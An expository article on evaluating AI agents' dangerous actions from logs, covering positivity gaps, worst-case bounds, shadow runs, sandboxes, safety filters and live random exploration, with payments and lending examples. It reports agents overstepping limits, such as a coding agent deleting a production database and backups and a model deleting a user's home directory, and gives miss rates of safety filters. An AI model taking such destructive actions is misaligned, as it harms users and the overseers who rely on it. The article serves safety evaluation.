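# Getting evidence about dangerous actions: live exploration, shadow runs, staged release, sandboxes and simulation

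## Why recorded runs say little about dangerous actions

An AI agent is a program, today usually a large language model with access to software tools, that carries out a task by taking actions such as looking up an order, sending a message, issuing a refund or deleting a file. Companies keep records of their agents' runs. When a company considers replacing one agent with another, the old agent's records are the easiest evidence to get about the new one. Statisticians use the term off-policy evaluation for judging a new agent or rule from an old one's records. They use it in recommendation, advertising and medicine, where trying a new rule on live users or patients costs money or does harm.

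The method works only for actions that the old agent sometimes took, and a careful operator prevents the old agent from taking dangerous ones, so evidence about dangerous actions has to come from another source. An operator can take the actions at random in live service, run the new agent in shadow without executing its decisions, release it to a few users, execute the actions in an isolated copy of the software, or simulate their results.

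### Judging one agent from another's record

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick an action in a given situation, usually with some randomness. The logging policy is the one that produced the recorded runs, and the target policy is the one the operator wants to judge. The propensity of an action is the probability that the logging policy would take it in a given situation.

A record contains the outcome of the action that the agent took and of no other. Ge, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Causal Decision Making*, describe estimating the missing outcomes as the fundamental challenge of causal inference. Off-policy evaluation meets it by counting some sessions more heavily than others. Suppose that the old agent grants a refund in 10% of complaints about late delivery, and the new agent would grant one in 30%. Refunds are then three times too rare in the record to represent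 the new agent, so the analyst counts each of them three times. Complaints without a refund are somewhat too common (90% against 70%), and each counts as 0.78 of a session. These multipliers are importance weights: the target policy's probability of the action divided by its propensity. The estimated harm rate is the weighted average

(1/n) Σ [π(a|s) / μ(a|s)] · h

where n is the number of sessions, s the situation, a the action that the old agent took, π(a|s) the target policy's probability of that action and μ(a|s) its propensity. The last term, h, is 1 if the session ended in harm and 0 if it did not. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, give the same formula for rewards in general.

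This method is hard to apply to language-model agents even when nothing dangerous is at stake. Operators often have not saved the propensities. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) had to estimate how likely the coach had been to pick each tool by fitting a model to the logs of 23 sessions, and the estimates had an average calibration error of about 16 percentage points. Long runs are also a problem because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. Gonuguntla (2026) points out in *The Replay Gap* that over 50 steps, very few runs still contribute much to the estimate. A run of that length has a weight of 0.005 if every step has a weight of 0.9, and 117 if every step has a weight of 1.1.

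The calculations from here on use one example, which is simple enough to avoid both problems. A company has a customer-support agent that can delete accounts, and it has logged 100,000 sessions with its old agent. In 1,000 of them (1%), the account is in dispute because, for example, two people claim it or the person asking for its deletion may not be the owner. The old agent never deletes a disputed account and always hands the case to staff. The new agent deletes the account in 20% of these sessions, and half of these deletions do harm. Nothing else in the example does harm, and the two agents behave alike in the other 99,000 sessions. The company wants to certify that the new agent causes no more than 1 harm per 1,000 sessions.

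In 100,000 sessions the new agent would make 200 such deletions, and 100 of them would do harm. Its true harm rate is 0.01 × 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.001, exactly the limit. The estimate from the record is zero because h is 0 in every recorded session. Each undisputed session has a weight of 1, and each disputed session has a weight of 0.8 because the new agent hands over 80% of those cases and the old agent hands over all of them.

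### What happens to the missing actions

The condition that fails here is positivity, also called coverage, overlap or full support. It requires every action that the target policy might take in a situation to have a propensity above zero: μ(a|s) > 0 whenever π(a|s) > 0. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) states the condition in this form for actions that are text generated by a language model.

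The condition is needed because the formula relies on a cancellation. In a given situation, an action enters the record with probability μ, and the formula multiplies its harm by π/μ. On average the action contributes μ × (π/μ) × harm, which simplifies to π × harm, the amount the target policy would have caused. An action with a propensity of zero never enters the record, so it contributes nothing to the estimate. This doesn't cause a division-by-zero error, because the formula runs only over actions that the old agent took.

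Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the resulting error equals minus the target policy's probability of the missing actions times their average outcome. For the support agent that is −(0.01 × 0.20 × 0.5) = −0.001, which cancels its entire harm rate. When h measures harm, the formula in effect treats a missing action as harmless, the most favorable assumption possible. The same happens in their example, where rewards run from −1 to 0 and a missing action counts as 0. A good policy earns −0.1 on average and a bad one −0.7. If the bad policy puts 60% or more of its probability on missing actions, choosing the policy with the best estimate may select the bad one, even with unlimited data.

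More data can make matters worse by increasing confidence in the wrong number. By the usual rule of thumb, zero harms in n sessions give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, here 0.00003. That bound is fair for the old agent but too low for the new one by a factor of more than 30, and a record ten times as long would make it too low by a factor of more than 300. Medical statisticians distinguish structural gaps in the data, which follow from a rule as this one does, from gaps that arise by chance in a small sample. *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands*, a paper on clinical trials, makes this distinction and notes that a larger sample does not fix structural gaps.

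Chance gaps shrink with more data, but often too slowly to help. Suppose the old agent had deleted the account in one of every 1,000 disputed cases. Positivity now holds, and the estimate is correct on average. But each logged deletion has a weight of 0.20/0.001 = 200, so a single harmful deletion gives an estimated harm rate of 0.002, twice the true rate. About 61% of records of this size would contain no harmful deletions, and the estimate would again be zero.

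An analyst can look for signs of a gap by averaging the weights, which should come to about 1 over many records if positivity holds. In the running example they average 0.998, and the missing 0.002 is the share of sessions in which the new agent would take an action that the old one never took. In a realistic record the weights vary far more. If their standard deviation is 1, the average over 100,000 sessions has a standard error of about 0.003, which is enough to hide a shortfall of 0.002. Even from a clear shortfall, the analyst could learn only how often the new agent would take the missing actions, not how much harm they would do.

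"Doubly robust" estimators try to fill the gap by combining importance weights with a model that predicts harm from the situation and the action. As Tamano (2025) explains in *DOLCE*, their error then depends on how wrong the model is about the missing actions. A model that has seen only deletions of undisputed accounts, which the customers wanted, will predict little harm from deleting disputed ones. Tamano's remedy computes the weights from an earlier situation, such as the state of the account a month ago, when there was no dispute and the old agent might still have deleted it. This works if the model's error, for a given earlier state and action, does not vary with the current situation. For the support agent, the model would have to be equally wrong about disputed and undisputed accounts, which can't be checked because the record contains no deletion of a disputed account.

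### Why the gap falls on dangerous actions

Operators remove actions because of the harm they might do, so the missing actions are more likely to be harmful than a random selection would be, and the resulting error is more likely to be large. Tamano says violations of positivity are common in real systems because logging policies often contain hard eligibility rules or safety constraints. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, gives a similar example from medicine. Guidelines exclude patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke from clot-dissolving treatment, so if doctors follow the guidelines, a registry will hold no data on what the treatment would do to these patients.

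For agents, such rules are standard advice. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* tells developers to rate each tool by, among other things, its reversibility and financial impact, and to pause for checks or call in a person before a high-risk function runs. Its examples of actions that need human oversight, cancelling orders and authorising large refunds, are from customer support. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic had a model classify 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, and the example given, an email to a customer, is much less serious than deleting an account.

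Human approval removes some actions from the record and makes the remaining ones unrepresentative. Suppose the old agent could propose deleting a disputed account, but staff approved only the clear cases, so that 2% of the logged deletions did harm. The propensity is above zero and the weights are acceptable, yet the estimated rate of harm for a new agent that acts without approval is 0.01 × 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.00004, one twenty-fifth of the true rate. The estimate is too low because the logging policy was the agent and its approver together, and the approver knew things about each case that nobody wrote down.

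Training also removes dangerous actions, but seldom completely. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid overwriting users' data and to ask for confirmation before high-risk actions. The largest model scored 0.98 on confirming financial transactions, but 0.83 on avoiding overwrites in a test that places user data in the way of the task. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the successor, GPT-6 Astra, reports that the newer model is significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions such as unauthorised transactions. Training leaves the propensity small and unknown, rather than zero as under a hard rule, so the analyst again has to use weights in the hundreds.

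Accidents can also lead to safeguards that make dangerous actions rarer in later logs. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, within nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. Until then, the cloud provider, Railway, had carried out such deletions immediately when a program requested them, with no way to undo them. It later recovered the data and, as ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* reports, introduced new guardrails for agents. This was a sensible response, but it means that later logs from the same service will contain fewer such deletions to learn from.

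Baheri and Wei (2026) demonstrate this failure in a small file system in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*. They logged thousands of episodes of a competent agent that never took the harmful routes. A method that assigned zero probability to unseen hazards certified that there was no risk, but an adversarial agent operating under that certificate caused harm every time.

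Positivity therefore conflicts with safety. To guarantee positivity, the company must let its logging agent sometimes take every action that the new agent might take, in every situation where the new agent might take it. For the support agent, this means deleting real customers' accounts in the middle of a dispute, even though the company expects half of the deletions to do harm. A company that refuses to do this can still work out what it can certify by assuming the worst about every action missing from the logs, but it will not learn what those actions do.

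### Choice and consequence

The harm rate of 0.001 is the product of three numbers, which can come from different sources. The 1% share of disputed accounts describes the customers, so we can get it from the old record. The 20% is how often the new agent takes the action on those accounts, and the 50% is how often the action then causes harm.

It is now easy to observe what a model would choose to do before it is deployed. Classical off-policy evaluation assumes that nobody can run the target policy before deployment. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) addresses the opposite situation, in which generating a language model's output costs little but finding out how good it is costs a lot. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI had the new model rewrite the last turn of past ChatGPT conversations, graded the results, and forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would violate its harassment policy.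 Harassing text is itself the violation, so seeing what the model writes is nearly enough to identify one. The same procedure would show that the support agent asks to delete 20% of disputed accounts, but it would not show that half of those deletions do harm, because no accounts would actually be deleted.

The consequence of an action often does not depend on which agent took it. Baheri and Wei assume this explicitly, because a delete command has the same effect on a file system whoever issued it. The assumption holds only if the description of the action includes everything that affects the consequence. For a file, that means its path; for an account, it would include who owns it and whether a backup exists. Where the assumption holds, a deletion by any system is evidence about the consequences of deletions by the new agent.

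The five routes differ in which of the two they observe for real.

| Route | Choice of the new agent | Consequence of the action |
|---|---|---|
| Live exploration: the operator takes the action at random, with known probability, in real service | No: a random draw picks the action | Yes |
| Shadow run: the new agent receives real inputs, but nothing executes its proposals | Yes, up to the point where its proposal would have changed the situation | No |
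| Canary release: the new agent serves a small share of real users | Yes | Yes, for those users |
| Sandbox: the action runs in an isolated copy of the software | In part: the agent really chooses, but in a staged setting | In part: the software really responds, but no customer feels the effect |
| Simulated tool: a program or language model invents the tool's response | In part: the agent really chooses, but in an invented setting | No |

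An operator can therefore take the 20% from a shadow run and the 50% from a sandbox, provided that each number also holds in real deployment. A simulator trained on the old record is a poor source for the 50%. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) trains such a simulator on logged runs and lets the new agent act inside it. If those runs contain no deletion of a disputed account, the simulator's output after such a deletion is a guess based on other cases.

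## What can be certified without taking the action

A company can check some safety criteria without deleting any accounts, because they concern only what the agent chooses to do. One example is "The agent asks to delete fewer than 1% of disputed accounts." The limit in the running example, 1 harm per 1,000 sessions, concerns what happens as a result of the agent's choices. To certify it, the company needs either evidence about what deletions do or an assumption in place of that evidence.

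### When the choice is enough

The company checks a criterion about choices by showing the agent situations from real sessions and counting how often it asks for the action in question. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to use such counts to bound the probability of a harmful output. It uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, a confidence interval for a probability that is valid at any sample size. If the agent asks for no deletion in 299 independent samples, the 95% upper bound on its deletion rate is just under 1%. The new support agent would fail this test because it would ask for a deletion in about 200 of 1,000 disputed cases. From that sample, the company would know the agent's deletion rate to within about 2.5 percentage points.

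An average over many cases can hide a few in which the agent is much more likely to delete. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that evaluations usually draw only one or a few outputs per input, which may give a false sense of security about that input. A company needs about 300 samples per case to check that the deletion rate is below 1% in every case. To reduce the computation, the paper's method samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweights the results. This method also depends on coverage, since the unsafe version has to produce the same harmful outputs as the real one, but getting that coverage takes only computing time.

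OpenAI applied a criterion about choices to its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex: choosing a destructive action is itself the violation, as with harassing text. Codex models had been more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's own edits, so OpenAI rewarded the model in training for leaving such edits alone and built an evaluation of destructive actions to measure the effect.

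Such criteria are less useful when a harmless-looking choice has a harmful result. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in 2026 that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in a handful of cases. The model mistakenly deleted the user's entire home directory while trying to redirect a setting to a temporary directory. A criterion based on the model's intended action would not have detected this error.

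### The worst-case bound

For a criterion about results, an analyst can allow for every possibility, from all missing actions being harmless to all of them doing harm. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split the quantity they want into two parts. The supported part comes from actions that the old agent sometimes took, and importance weighting can estimate it. The other part comes from the missing actions. It cannot be less than zero or more than the probability that the new agent takes one of them, so

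supported part ≤ harm rate ≤ supported part + probability of a missing action.

In the running example, the supported part is zero and the probability of a missing action is 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002, so the harm rate lies between 0 and 0.002. The limit of 0.001 is in the middle of this interval, so the company can neither certify nor reject the agent, and a longer record would not help.

The same bound does certify a more cautious agent. If the new agent deletes the account in under 10% of disputed cases, the probability of a missing action is below 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001, so the agent stays within the 0.001 limit even if every deletion does harm. Sampling error lowers the threshold to about 9%, because the 1% share of disputed accounts is an estimate and zero recorded harms are compatible with a true rate of up to 0.00003. Both thresholds also assume that the supported part contributes almost no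 harm. If it contributed 0.0004, only 0.0006 would remain for the missing actions, and the agent could delete at most 6% of disputed accounts.

*Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) extends this approach to actions that the old policy took very rarely. It sets a propensity threshold and assumes the worst about everything below it. If the old agent had deleted one in every 1,000 disputed accounts, the weighted estimate would depend on whether the record contained a harmful deletion. An analyst who treats those deletions as missing instead gets a stable interval from 0 to 0.002. According to the paper, such bounds are informative when the uncovered group is small compared with the effect in the rest.

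The interval widens quickly as runs get longer. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, explain that a single action the old policy could never have taken leaves the whole run without a valid weight. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of taking such an action at each of 50 steps, about 4.9% of its runs will contain at least one. Assuming the worst about those runs gives an upper bound of at least 4.9%, even if nearly all of them end well.

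Comparing two agents can be easier than judging one. Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints*, proves that actions missing from the record cancel out of the difference between two policies if both policies take them with the same probability in the same situations. Suppose a second candidate deletes 15% of disputed accounts instead of 20% and otherwise behaves like the first. Its harm rate is lower by between 0 and 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, however often deletions cause harm. Li tested the idea on public tool-calling tasks by having a new policy use the old policy's choice wherever the two differed on an untried tool. Li could then identify the difference from the record in all five runs with missing tools, but after allowing for sampling error, could not certify an improvement in any of 15 runs. Knowing the difference also does not show whether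 either agent meets an absolute limit such as 1 in 1,000, because both could be above it.

### Assuming that similar cases turn out alike

The worst-case bound does not use the record's data on similar cases. Khan and colleagues narrow it by assuming that an action's average outcome changes only gradually from one situation to another. The average outcomes in situations x₁ and x₂ may differ by at most L × d(x₁, x₂), where d is the distance between the situations and the analyst chooses the number L. A small L is a strong assumption, and as L grows, the interval widens until it equals the worst-case one.

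They tested this on 2009 records of clicks on Yahoo front-page articles. Yahoo had picked the articles at random, so the true click rates were available for comparison. They used these records to construct a log in which some visitors never saw certain articles, then used the log to evaluate policies that would show those visitors the missing articles. Between 4.3% and 16.8% of visits lacked coverage. With L = 1, the intervals were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the worst-case ones. A model's predictions without bounds overestimated the click rate, and the intervals corrected for this.

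For the support agent, the weak point is the choice of L. Suppose the company scores every account from 0 to 1 by how doubtful its ownership is. The accounts the old agent deleted score up to 0.2, and none of those deletions did harm. The disputed accounts all score higher and average 0.6. With L = 1, deleting a disputed account does harm at most 40% of the time on average, and the upper bound on the harm rate is 0.002 × 0.4 = 0.0008. The company would certify the agent, although its true harm rate is 0.001. Half of the deletions of disputed accounts do harm, so L would have to be at least 1.25.

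Nobody can detect this error from the record alone. Khan and colleagues note that data from the covered region can show that L is too small but not that it is large enough, because outcomes may change much faster outside that region. Every deletion in this record was harmless, so the record is compatible with any L, including zero. The researchers advise calculating how large L could be before the policy fails the criterion, then asking experts whether that value is plausible. They also warn that the bounds become loose when many features describe each situation, since most situations are then far apart. This is likely to be a problem for agents whose situations are whole conversations.

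Khan and colleagues also consider a weaker assumption, that the outcome only rises or only falls as some score increases. This would not help the company. If harm rises with doubt about ownership, the harmless deletions of undisputed accounts show only that the harm from deleting disputed accounts is at least zero. They give no upper bound on that harm.

### Restricting the agent or filling in the outcomes

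Sachdeva and colleagues tested three remedies for training a new policy from a record with missing actions, using two datasets in which they knew the reward for every action. One was CIFAR10, a collection of small images, where the action is to pick a label and the reward is 1 if the label is right. The other was a set of credit-card records, rearranged to offer eight actions each. They created gaps in the record by setting every propensity below 0.01 to zero.

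One remedy is to forbid the missing actions by setting their probabilities to zero in the new policy and raising the others in proportion. The support agent would then hand every disputed case to staff, and the company could certify the agent from the old record. This requires no assumption about consequences, but the company must be able to do without the missing actions. The remedy performed poorly in the experiments, probably because the best action was often among those removed.

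Li found a similar loss with simulated office tools. A policy's score fell from 0.51 to 0.36 when the logs it learned from contained no trials of three of the tools. The score rewards success and penalises cost and unsafe outcomes. Two of those three tools were the ones that check for approval before closing a ticket or granting a discount, so limiting an agent to familiar actions can also remove the safer ones.

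Another remedy keeps the missing actions and fills in their rewards. The analyst can assume the lowest possible reward, as in the worst-case bound, or use a model's prediction. Using predictions generally produced better policies than assuming the worst case. But when the researchers trained the model on fewer features of each case, the methods that relied on it did substantially worse. These methods assume that the model's predictions are right for actions missing from the data. *Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins* (2026) fills such gaps in medical data with a model of the underlying mechanism, a method related to simulation. Its example is patients who lose a lot of weight early without side effects and so practically never stop treatment at six months. For these patients, the data don't narrow the range of possible outcomes of stopping.

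The remaining remedy lets the new policy take missing actions, but caps their total probability at a small number κ. This did well on both datasets and, unlike the predictions, did not depend on a model of the rewards. With 81% of actions missing on CIFAR10, policies trained this way were about 85% accurate, compared with 57% for the network behind the logging policy. But these scores are averages, and a wrong choice only mislabelled one image. For rare and serious harms, the cap itself is the useful part. Setting κ to 0.001 limits the support agent to deleting 10% of disputed accounts, which is the threshold from the worst-case bound.

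Sachdeva and colleagues enforce the cap by checking how far the average importance weight falls short of 1. For a cap as small as 0.001, this requires far too much data. If the rarest action in the record has a propensity of 1%, their guarantee requires more than 70 billion sessions for 95% confidence. It is much easier to run the new agent on recorded situations and count the deletions it requests.

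### Small shifts of the old policy

Some policies need no positivity because their definition starts from the logging policy. Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, multiplies the odds of an action by a factor δ, which changes a propensity μ to

δμ / (δμ + 1 − μ).

With δ = 1.5, a propensity of 50% becomes 60%, and 5% becomes 7.3%. A propensity of zero remains zero, so the new policy never takes an action missing from the record. *Incremental causal effects* (Bonvini, McClean and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this shift with the usual comparison in medicine, between treating everyone and treating no one. The shift shows what would happen if treatment became somewhat more or less likely.

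For the support agent, this works only if the old agent sometimes deleted disputed accounts, because multiplying odds of zero leaves them at zero. If it deleted one in 1,000, the company could estimate the effect of doubling the odds, and each logged deletion would have a weight of only about 2. Reaching the new agent's 20% would mean multiplying the odds by 250, and each deletion would again have a weight of 200. *Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Zhao, Chambaz and colleagues, 2023) lets δ differ from person to person, which allows much more varied policies but still cannot add an action the old agent never took. Kennedy describes these shifts as more descriptive than prescriptive. A company can use them to learn whether slightly more of a rare action would do harm, but not to evaluate an agent that does something new.

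### Forbidding the action

A filter with a fixed rule can stop the agent from deleting disputed accounts. This works well if the software reliably marks which accounts are in dispute and every deletion passes through the filter. But the danger often depends on context, and then the filter has to use judgement and needs its own test.

Anthropic tested such a filter for its coding agent, Claude Code, and reported the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In the study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and one of the permission requests they saw contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the filter blocked 89% of the same commands. None of the commands ran, so tests like this do no damage.

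On real mistakes by the agent, the filter did somewhat worse. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. A stricter first stage on its own missed 6.6% but blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. The test set is small because each example requires the agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session. With 52 examples, the full filter's true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%.

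An imperfect filter can bring the worst-case bound below the limit. If a filter for the support agent missed 30% of deletions of disputed accounts, the probability of one getting through would be 0.002 × 0.3 = 0.0006. That is below the limit even if every such deletion did harm. Ignoring sampling error, any miss rate under 50% would be low enough. The company would have to measure the miss rate on its own agent's deletions, since Anthropic's figures are for coding.

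But some agents are useful only because they may take risky actions. If the company wants the new agent to settle disputes without staff, a filter that blocks nearly every deletion defeats the purpose. The filter has to stop the harmful half of the deletions and allow the rest. *CORA* (2026) describes one for agents that operate mobile phones. It gives each proposed action a risk score and executes only those below a threshold, set to keep the expected share of harmful executed actions within a chosen limit. Setting the threshold requires a sample of proposed actions, each labelled by whether executing it does harm. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the formula requires at least 999 labelled actions, even if none is harmful. The old record contains no such labels for disputed accounts.

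## Taking risky actions at random in live service

An operator can produce the missing records through live exploration, which means taking the avoided action in a small, random share of real cases. This shows what the action does to real customers, but it harms some of them.

### How the draw works

The operator first decides which blocked action to explore, and in which situations. The software must be able to recognise the action, for example as a call to the delete function on a disputed account. Gonuguntla notes that a language model's possible actions are unbounded text, so the logging policy gives almost every one of them a tiny probability. Nobody could explore every possible wording, but the operator can explore whether or not the function is called. The operator can also exclude cases that seem too dangerous, but then learns nothing about them from exploration, and the analyst must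 keep assuming the worst about them.

For each eligible case, the software draws a random number. It deletes the account with a set probability, say 1%, and otherwise sends the case to staff as usual. It records the situation, the probability and the action at the time, so nobody has to estimate the probability afterwards. It should draw only once per account. If it drew again at every request, someone trying to delete a stranger's account could keep asking and would have an even chance of success after 69 requests.

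Then the company waits for the outcome, because some owners will discover the loss only when they next try to log in. If the company stops counting after a month and a fifth of the harmed owners complain later, its estimate will be a fifth too low. Finally, the analyst applies the importance weights. The new agent deletes 20% of disputed accounts and the draw deletes 1%, so each harmful deletion in the record counts 0.20/0.01 = 20 times.

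### Fraud filters and payment routing

Stripe, a payments company, used this method to check its fraud filter, which scores each payment and blocks those with high scores. Manapat explains in *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* that Stripe cannot observe whether the cardholder would have disputed a payment that it blocked. Senthil Nathan adds in *Train, Evaluate, Repeat* that a model trained only on payments that went through has too few examples of fraud, and loses the ability to detect the kinds that its predecessor blocked.

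Stripe's first solution was to let through 5% of the charges it believed to be fraudulent and give each a weight of 1/0.05 = 20. Suppose the filter flags 1,000 charges, 50 of them go through, and 40 of those 50 turn out to be fraudulent. Each of the 50 stands for 20 flagged charges, so about 800 of the 1,000 were fraudulent and about 200 were legitimate ones that the filter wrongly flagged. Stripe can also train its next model on the weighted charges.

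Stripe later replaced the flat 5% with a probability that falls as the fraud score rises. This costs less because the charges with the highest scores are the most likely to be fraudulent. Suppose the filter flags 6,000 borderline charges, half of them fraudulent, and 4,000 obvious ones, 95% of them fraudulent. A flat 5% lets through 340 frauds, 150 of them borderline and 190 obvious. If Stripe keeps the 5% for borderline charges but lets through only 0.5% of the obvious ones, the total falls to 169.

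Stripe learns less about the obvious cases under the cheaper design. The 4,000 obvious charges include 200 honest ones. The flat design would let through about 10 of these, and the cheaper design about one, with a weight of 200. In 37% of samples, the cheaper design would let through none, and Stripe would estimate that it had wrongly blocked nobody in this group. That matters little if the next model differs from the current one mainly on borderline charges, but it matters a lot if the filter is systematically wrong about some group of honest customers and gives them all very high scores.

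Adyen, another payments company, uses records of its random exploration to evaluate new policies. Its software adjusts the details of a payment to make the customer's bank more likely to authorise it. *Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen* (Egg, 2025) explains that the software normally picks the adjustment with the best predicted result, which leaves no usable propensities. But for a small share of traffic it picks at random, with probabilities the analyst knows.

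Over a year, Egg compared estimates from these records with the results of A/B tests in which Adyen had run the new policies on live payments. The weighted estimates had a correlation above 0.8 with the test results in every week. Estimates from a model that predicted the outcomes of adjustments had a negative correlation with the test results, and the doubly robust estimator, which relies partly on that model, had a correlation near zero. Filling gaps with predictions can therefore give poor estimates, even where data are plentiful.

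The estimates became stable at about a million transactions. Adyen had found 58% of its A/B tests flat or inconclusive, and Egg projects that finding better policies sooner would add 9 to 54 million successful transactions over six months. Adyen uses the estimates to choose which policies to test, and still runs an A/B test before adopting one. A high correlation is enough for choosing which policies to test, because it shows that the estimates rank policies well. It would not be enough to certify a limit such as 1 harm per 1,000 sessions, because estimates that were all half the true value would correlate just as well.

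### The price in harmed customers

Adyen can collect so many random trials because the worst result of a poor adjustment is usually a declined payment. Each of the support agent's trials deletes an account. The table shows what the company would get from its 100,000 sessions, 1,000 of which involve disputed accounts.

| Share of disputed sessions explored | Deletions | Harmed customers | Estimated harm rate, with 95% margin |
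|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | about 5 | 0.001 ± 0.0009 |
| 10% | 100 | about 50 | 0.001 ± 0.0003 |
| 20% | 200 | about 100 | 0.001 ± 0.0002 |

In the first row, each harmful deletion has a weight of 20, so it adds 20/100,000 = 0.0002 to the estimate. The number of harmful deletions averages 5 with a standard deviation of about 2.2. The margin is therefore 1.96 × 2.2 × 0.0002, or about 0.0009, nearly as large as the estimate. In the last row, the exploration rate equals the rate at which the new agent would delete accounts, so exploring does as much harm as putting the new agent into service.

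Harm grows in proportion to the number of deletions, while the error shrinks only with the square root of that number. Ten times as many harmed customers make the estimate about three times as precise. Going more slowly does not help, because the precision depends on how many harmful deletions the record contains, however long they take to collect. Exploring 1% of disputed cases over a million sessions still harms about 50 customers and gives the same margin of 0.0003.

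Statisticians who design clinical trials have studied the same conflict. Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023), in *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, point out that minimising participants' losses during an experiment makes a treatment's effect harder to measure, because few people receive the worse treatment. *Privacy Preserving Adaptive Experiment Design* (2024) proves that, for its method, the total loss multiplied by the squared error stays below a fixed bound, however many patients take part. The support agent's results follow the same pattern, with the number of harmed customers times the squared standard error equal to about 0.000001 in each of the first two rows.

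The company can reduce the margin somewhat by using exploration only to find out how often a deletion does harm, and taking the other two parts of the harm rate from the old record and a shadow run. The margin falls from 0.0009 to about 0.0006 with 10 deletions, and from 0.0003 to 0.0002 with 100.

Used this way, exploration takes few trials when the action turns out to be safe. The new agent meets its limit if no more than half of its deletions do harm. Five harmless random deletions would be enough to conclude this with 95% confidence, because at a harm rate of 50% there would be only a 3% chance of seeing five in a row. But if half of the deletions really do harm, the company has a 75% chance of harming someone within the first two. Because that rate is exactly at the limit, the company could also go on deleting accounts indefinitely without certifying the agent.

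All this assumes that the new agent deletes each disputed account with the same 20% probability. Suppose instead that it always deletes one recognisable fifth of them and never deletes the rest. A blind draw would still harm about five customers for every ten deletions, but on average eight of those ten deletions would be of accounts that the new agent would have left alone. Those eight have a weight of zero, so the harm they cause provides no information about the agent.

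### Lenders that approved rejected applicants

Lenders have the same gap in their records, because they never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. A few have filled it by approving at random some applicants they would normally reject. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (*Fighting Sampling Bias*, 2024) used such a sample to check methods for building and testing credit-scoring models. Testing the methods on previously accepted clients gave misleading results. Inferring whether rejected applicants would have repaid improved the models only modestly, and correcting a model's evaluation for the missing applicants was more useful. The researchers estimate that a lender using the corrected evaluation to decide how many applicants to accept would earn about 8% more.

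*Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2007) gives the fullest account of such an experiment, run with a South African lender that made four-month loans at an annual rate of 200%. Loan officers sorted the rejected applicants into 705 egregious cases and 787 marginal ones. A computer then told the officers to approve a random selection of the marginal applicants, with a probability of 50% for those with better credit scores and 25% for those with worse ones. Like Stripe's second design, this one took the riskier actions less often. It also excluded the egregious cases altogether, so the results don't show what loans would have done for those 705 people.

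The officers had a financial incentive to avoid risk, and they made only 53% of the loans that the computer had selected for approval. The applicants who received loans were therefore not a random sample, since officers had picked the ones they trusted. Karlan and Zinman instead compared everyone the computer had selected with everyone it had not, whether or not they got a loan. Staff vetoes of the support agent's deletions would cause the same problem. The company would have to record each random draw as well as whether a deletion followed, and its comparison would then describe deletions under staff review, not those of an agent acting alone.

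Six to twelve months later, the selected applicants were more likely to have kept their jobs, had higher incomes and had gone hungry less often, but they also reported more depression and stress. The lender appears to have made a profit on the extra loans. By following its rule, the lender had evidently been turning away people whom a loan would have helped.

Karlan and Zinman's *Microcredit in Theory and Practice* reports a less encouraging experiment in the Philippines. A bank scored small-business owners from 0 to 100 and rejected everyone below 31. It approved applicants at random in the next two bands, with a probability of 60% for scores of 31 to 45 and 85% for scores of 46 to 59. Borrowers paid a third of the loans late at some point, and the bank wrote off 7.4%. After 11 to 22 months, the applicants randomly selected for a loan had fewer businesses and employees than those randomly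 rejected, and their well-being was slightly lower, but they were better able to cope with risk. The bank could not have predicted these effects from repayment records alone, so a company that explores also has to decide in advance which harms to look for, and in whom.

### Random draws inside language-model agents

In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) run this kind of experiment on language-model agents, but they randomise a safeguard instead of a dangerous action. Their main test uses a benchmark in which a customer-support agent handles simulated customers' orders. Each tool call the agent proposes has a 1/2 chance of being sent to a stronger model for review; otherwise it runs directly. The reviewer can approve the call, replace it or ask the customer for more information. The researchers record the proposed call, everything that happened before it, whether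 it was sent for review and whether the task eventually succeeded.

Reviewing a proposed order cancellation made success more likely for an agent built on the small model GPT-5 nano, but the result for changes of payment method was inconclusive. Sawarni and colleagues also used 2,280 randomised runs to predict how well nine review policies would work, such as reviewing every request for order details and nothing else. They then ran each policy 456 times, and the measured gain fell within the predicted interval for eight of the nine.

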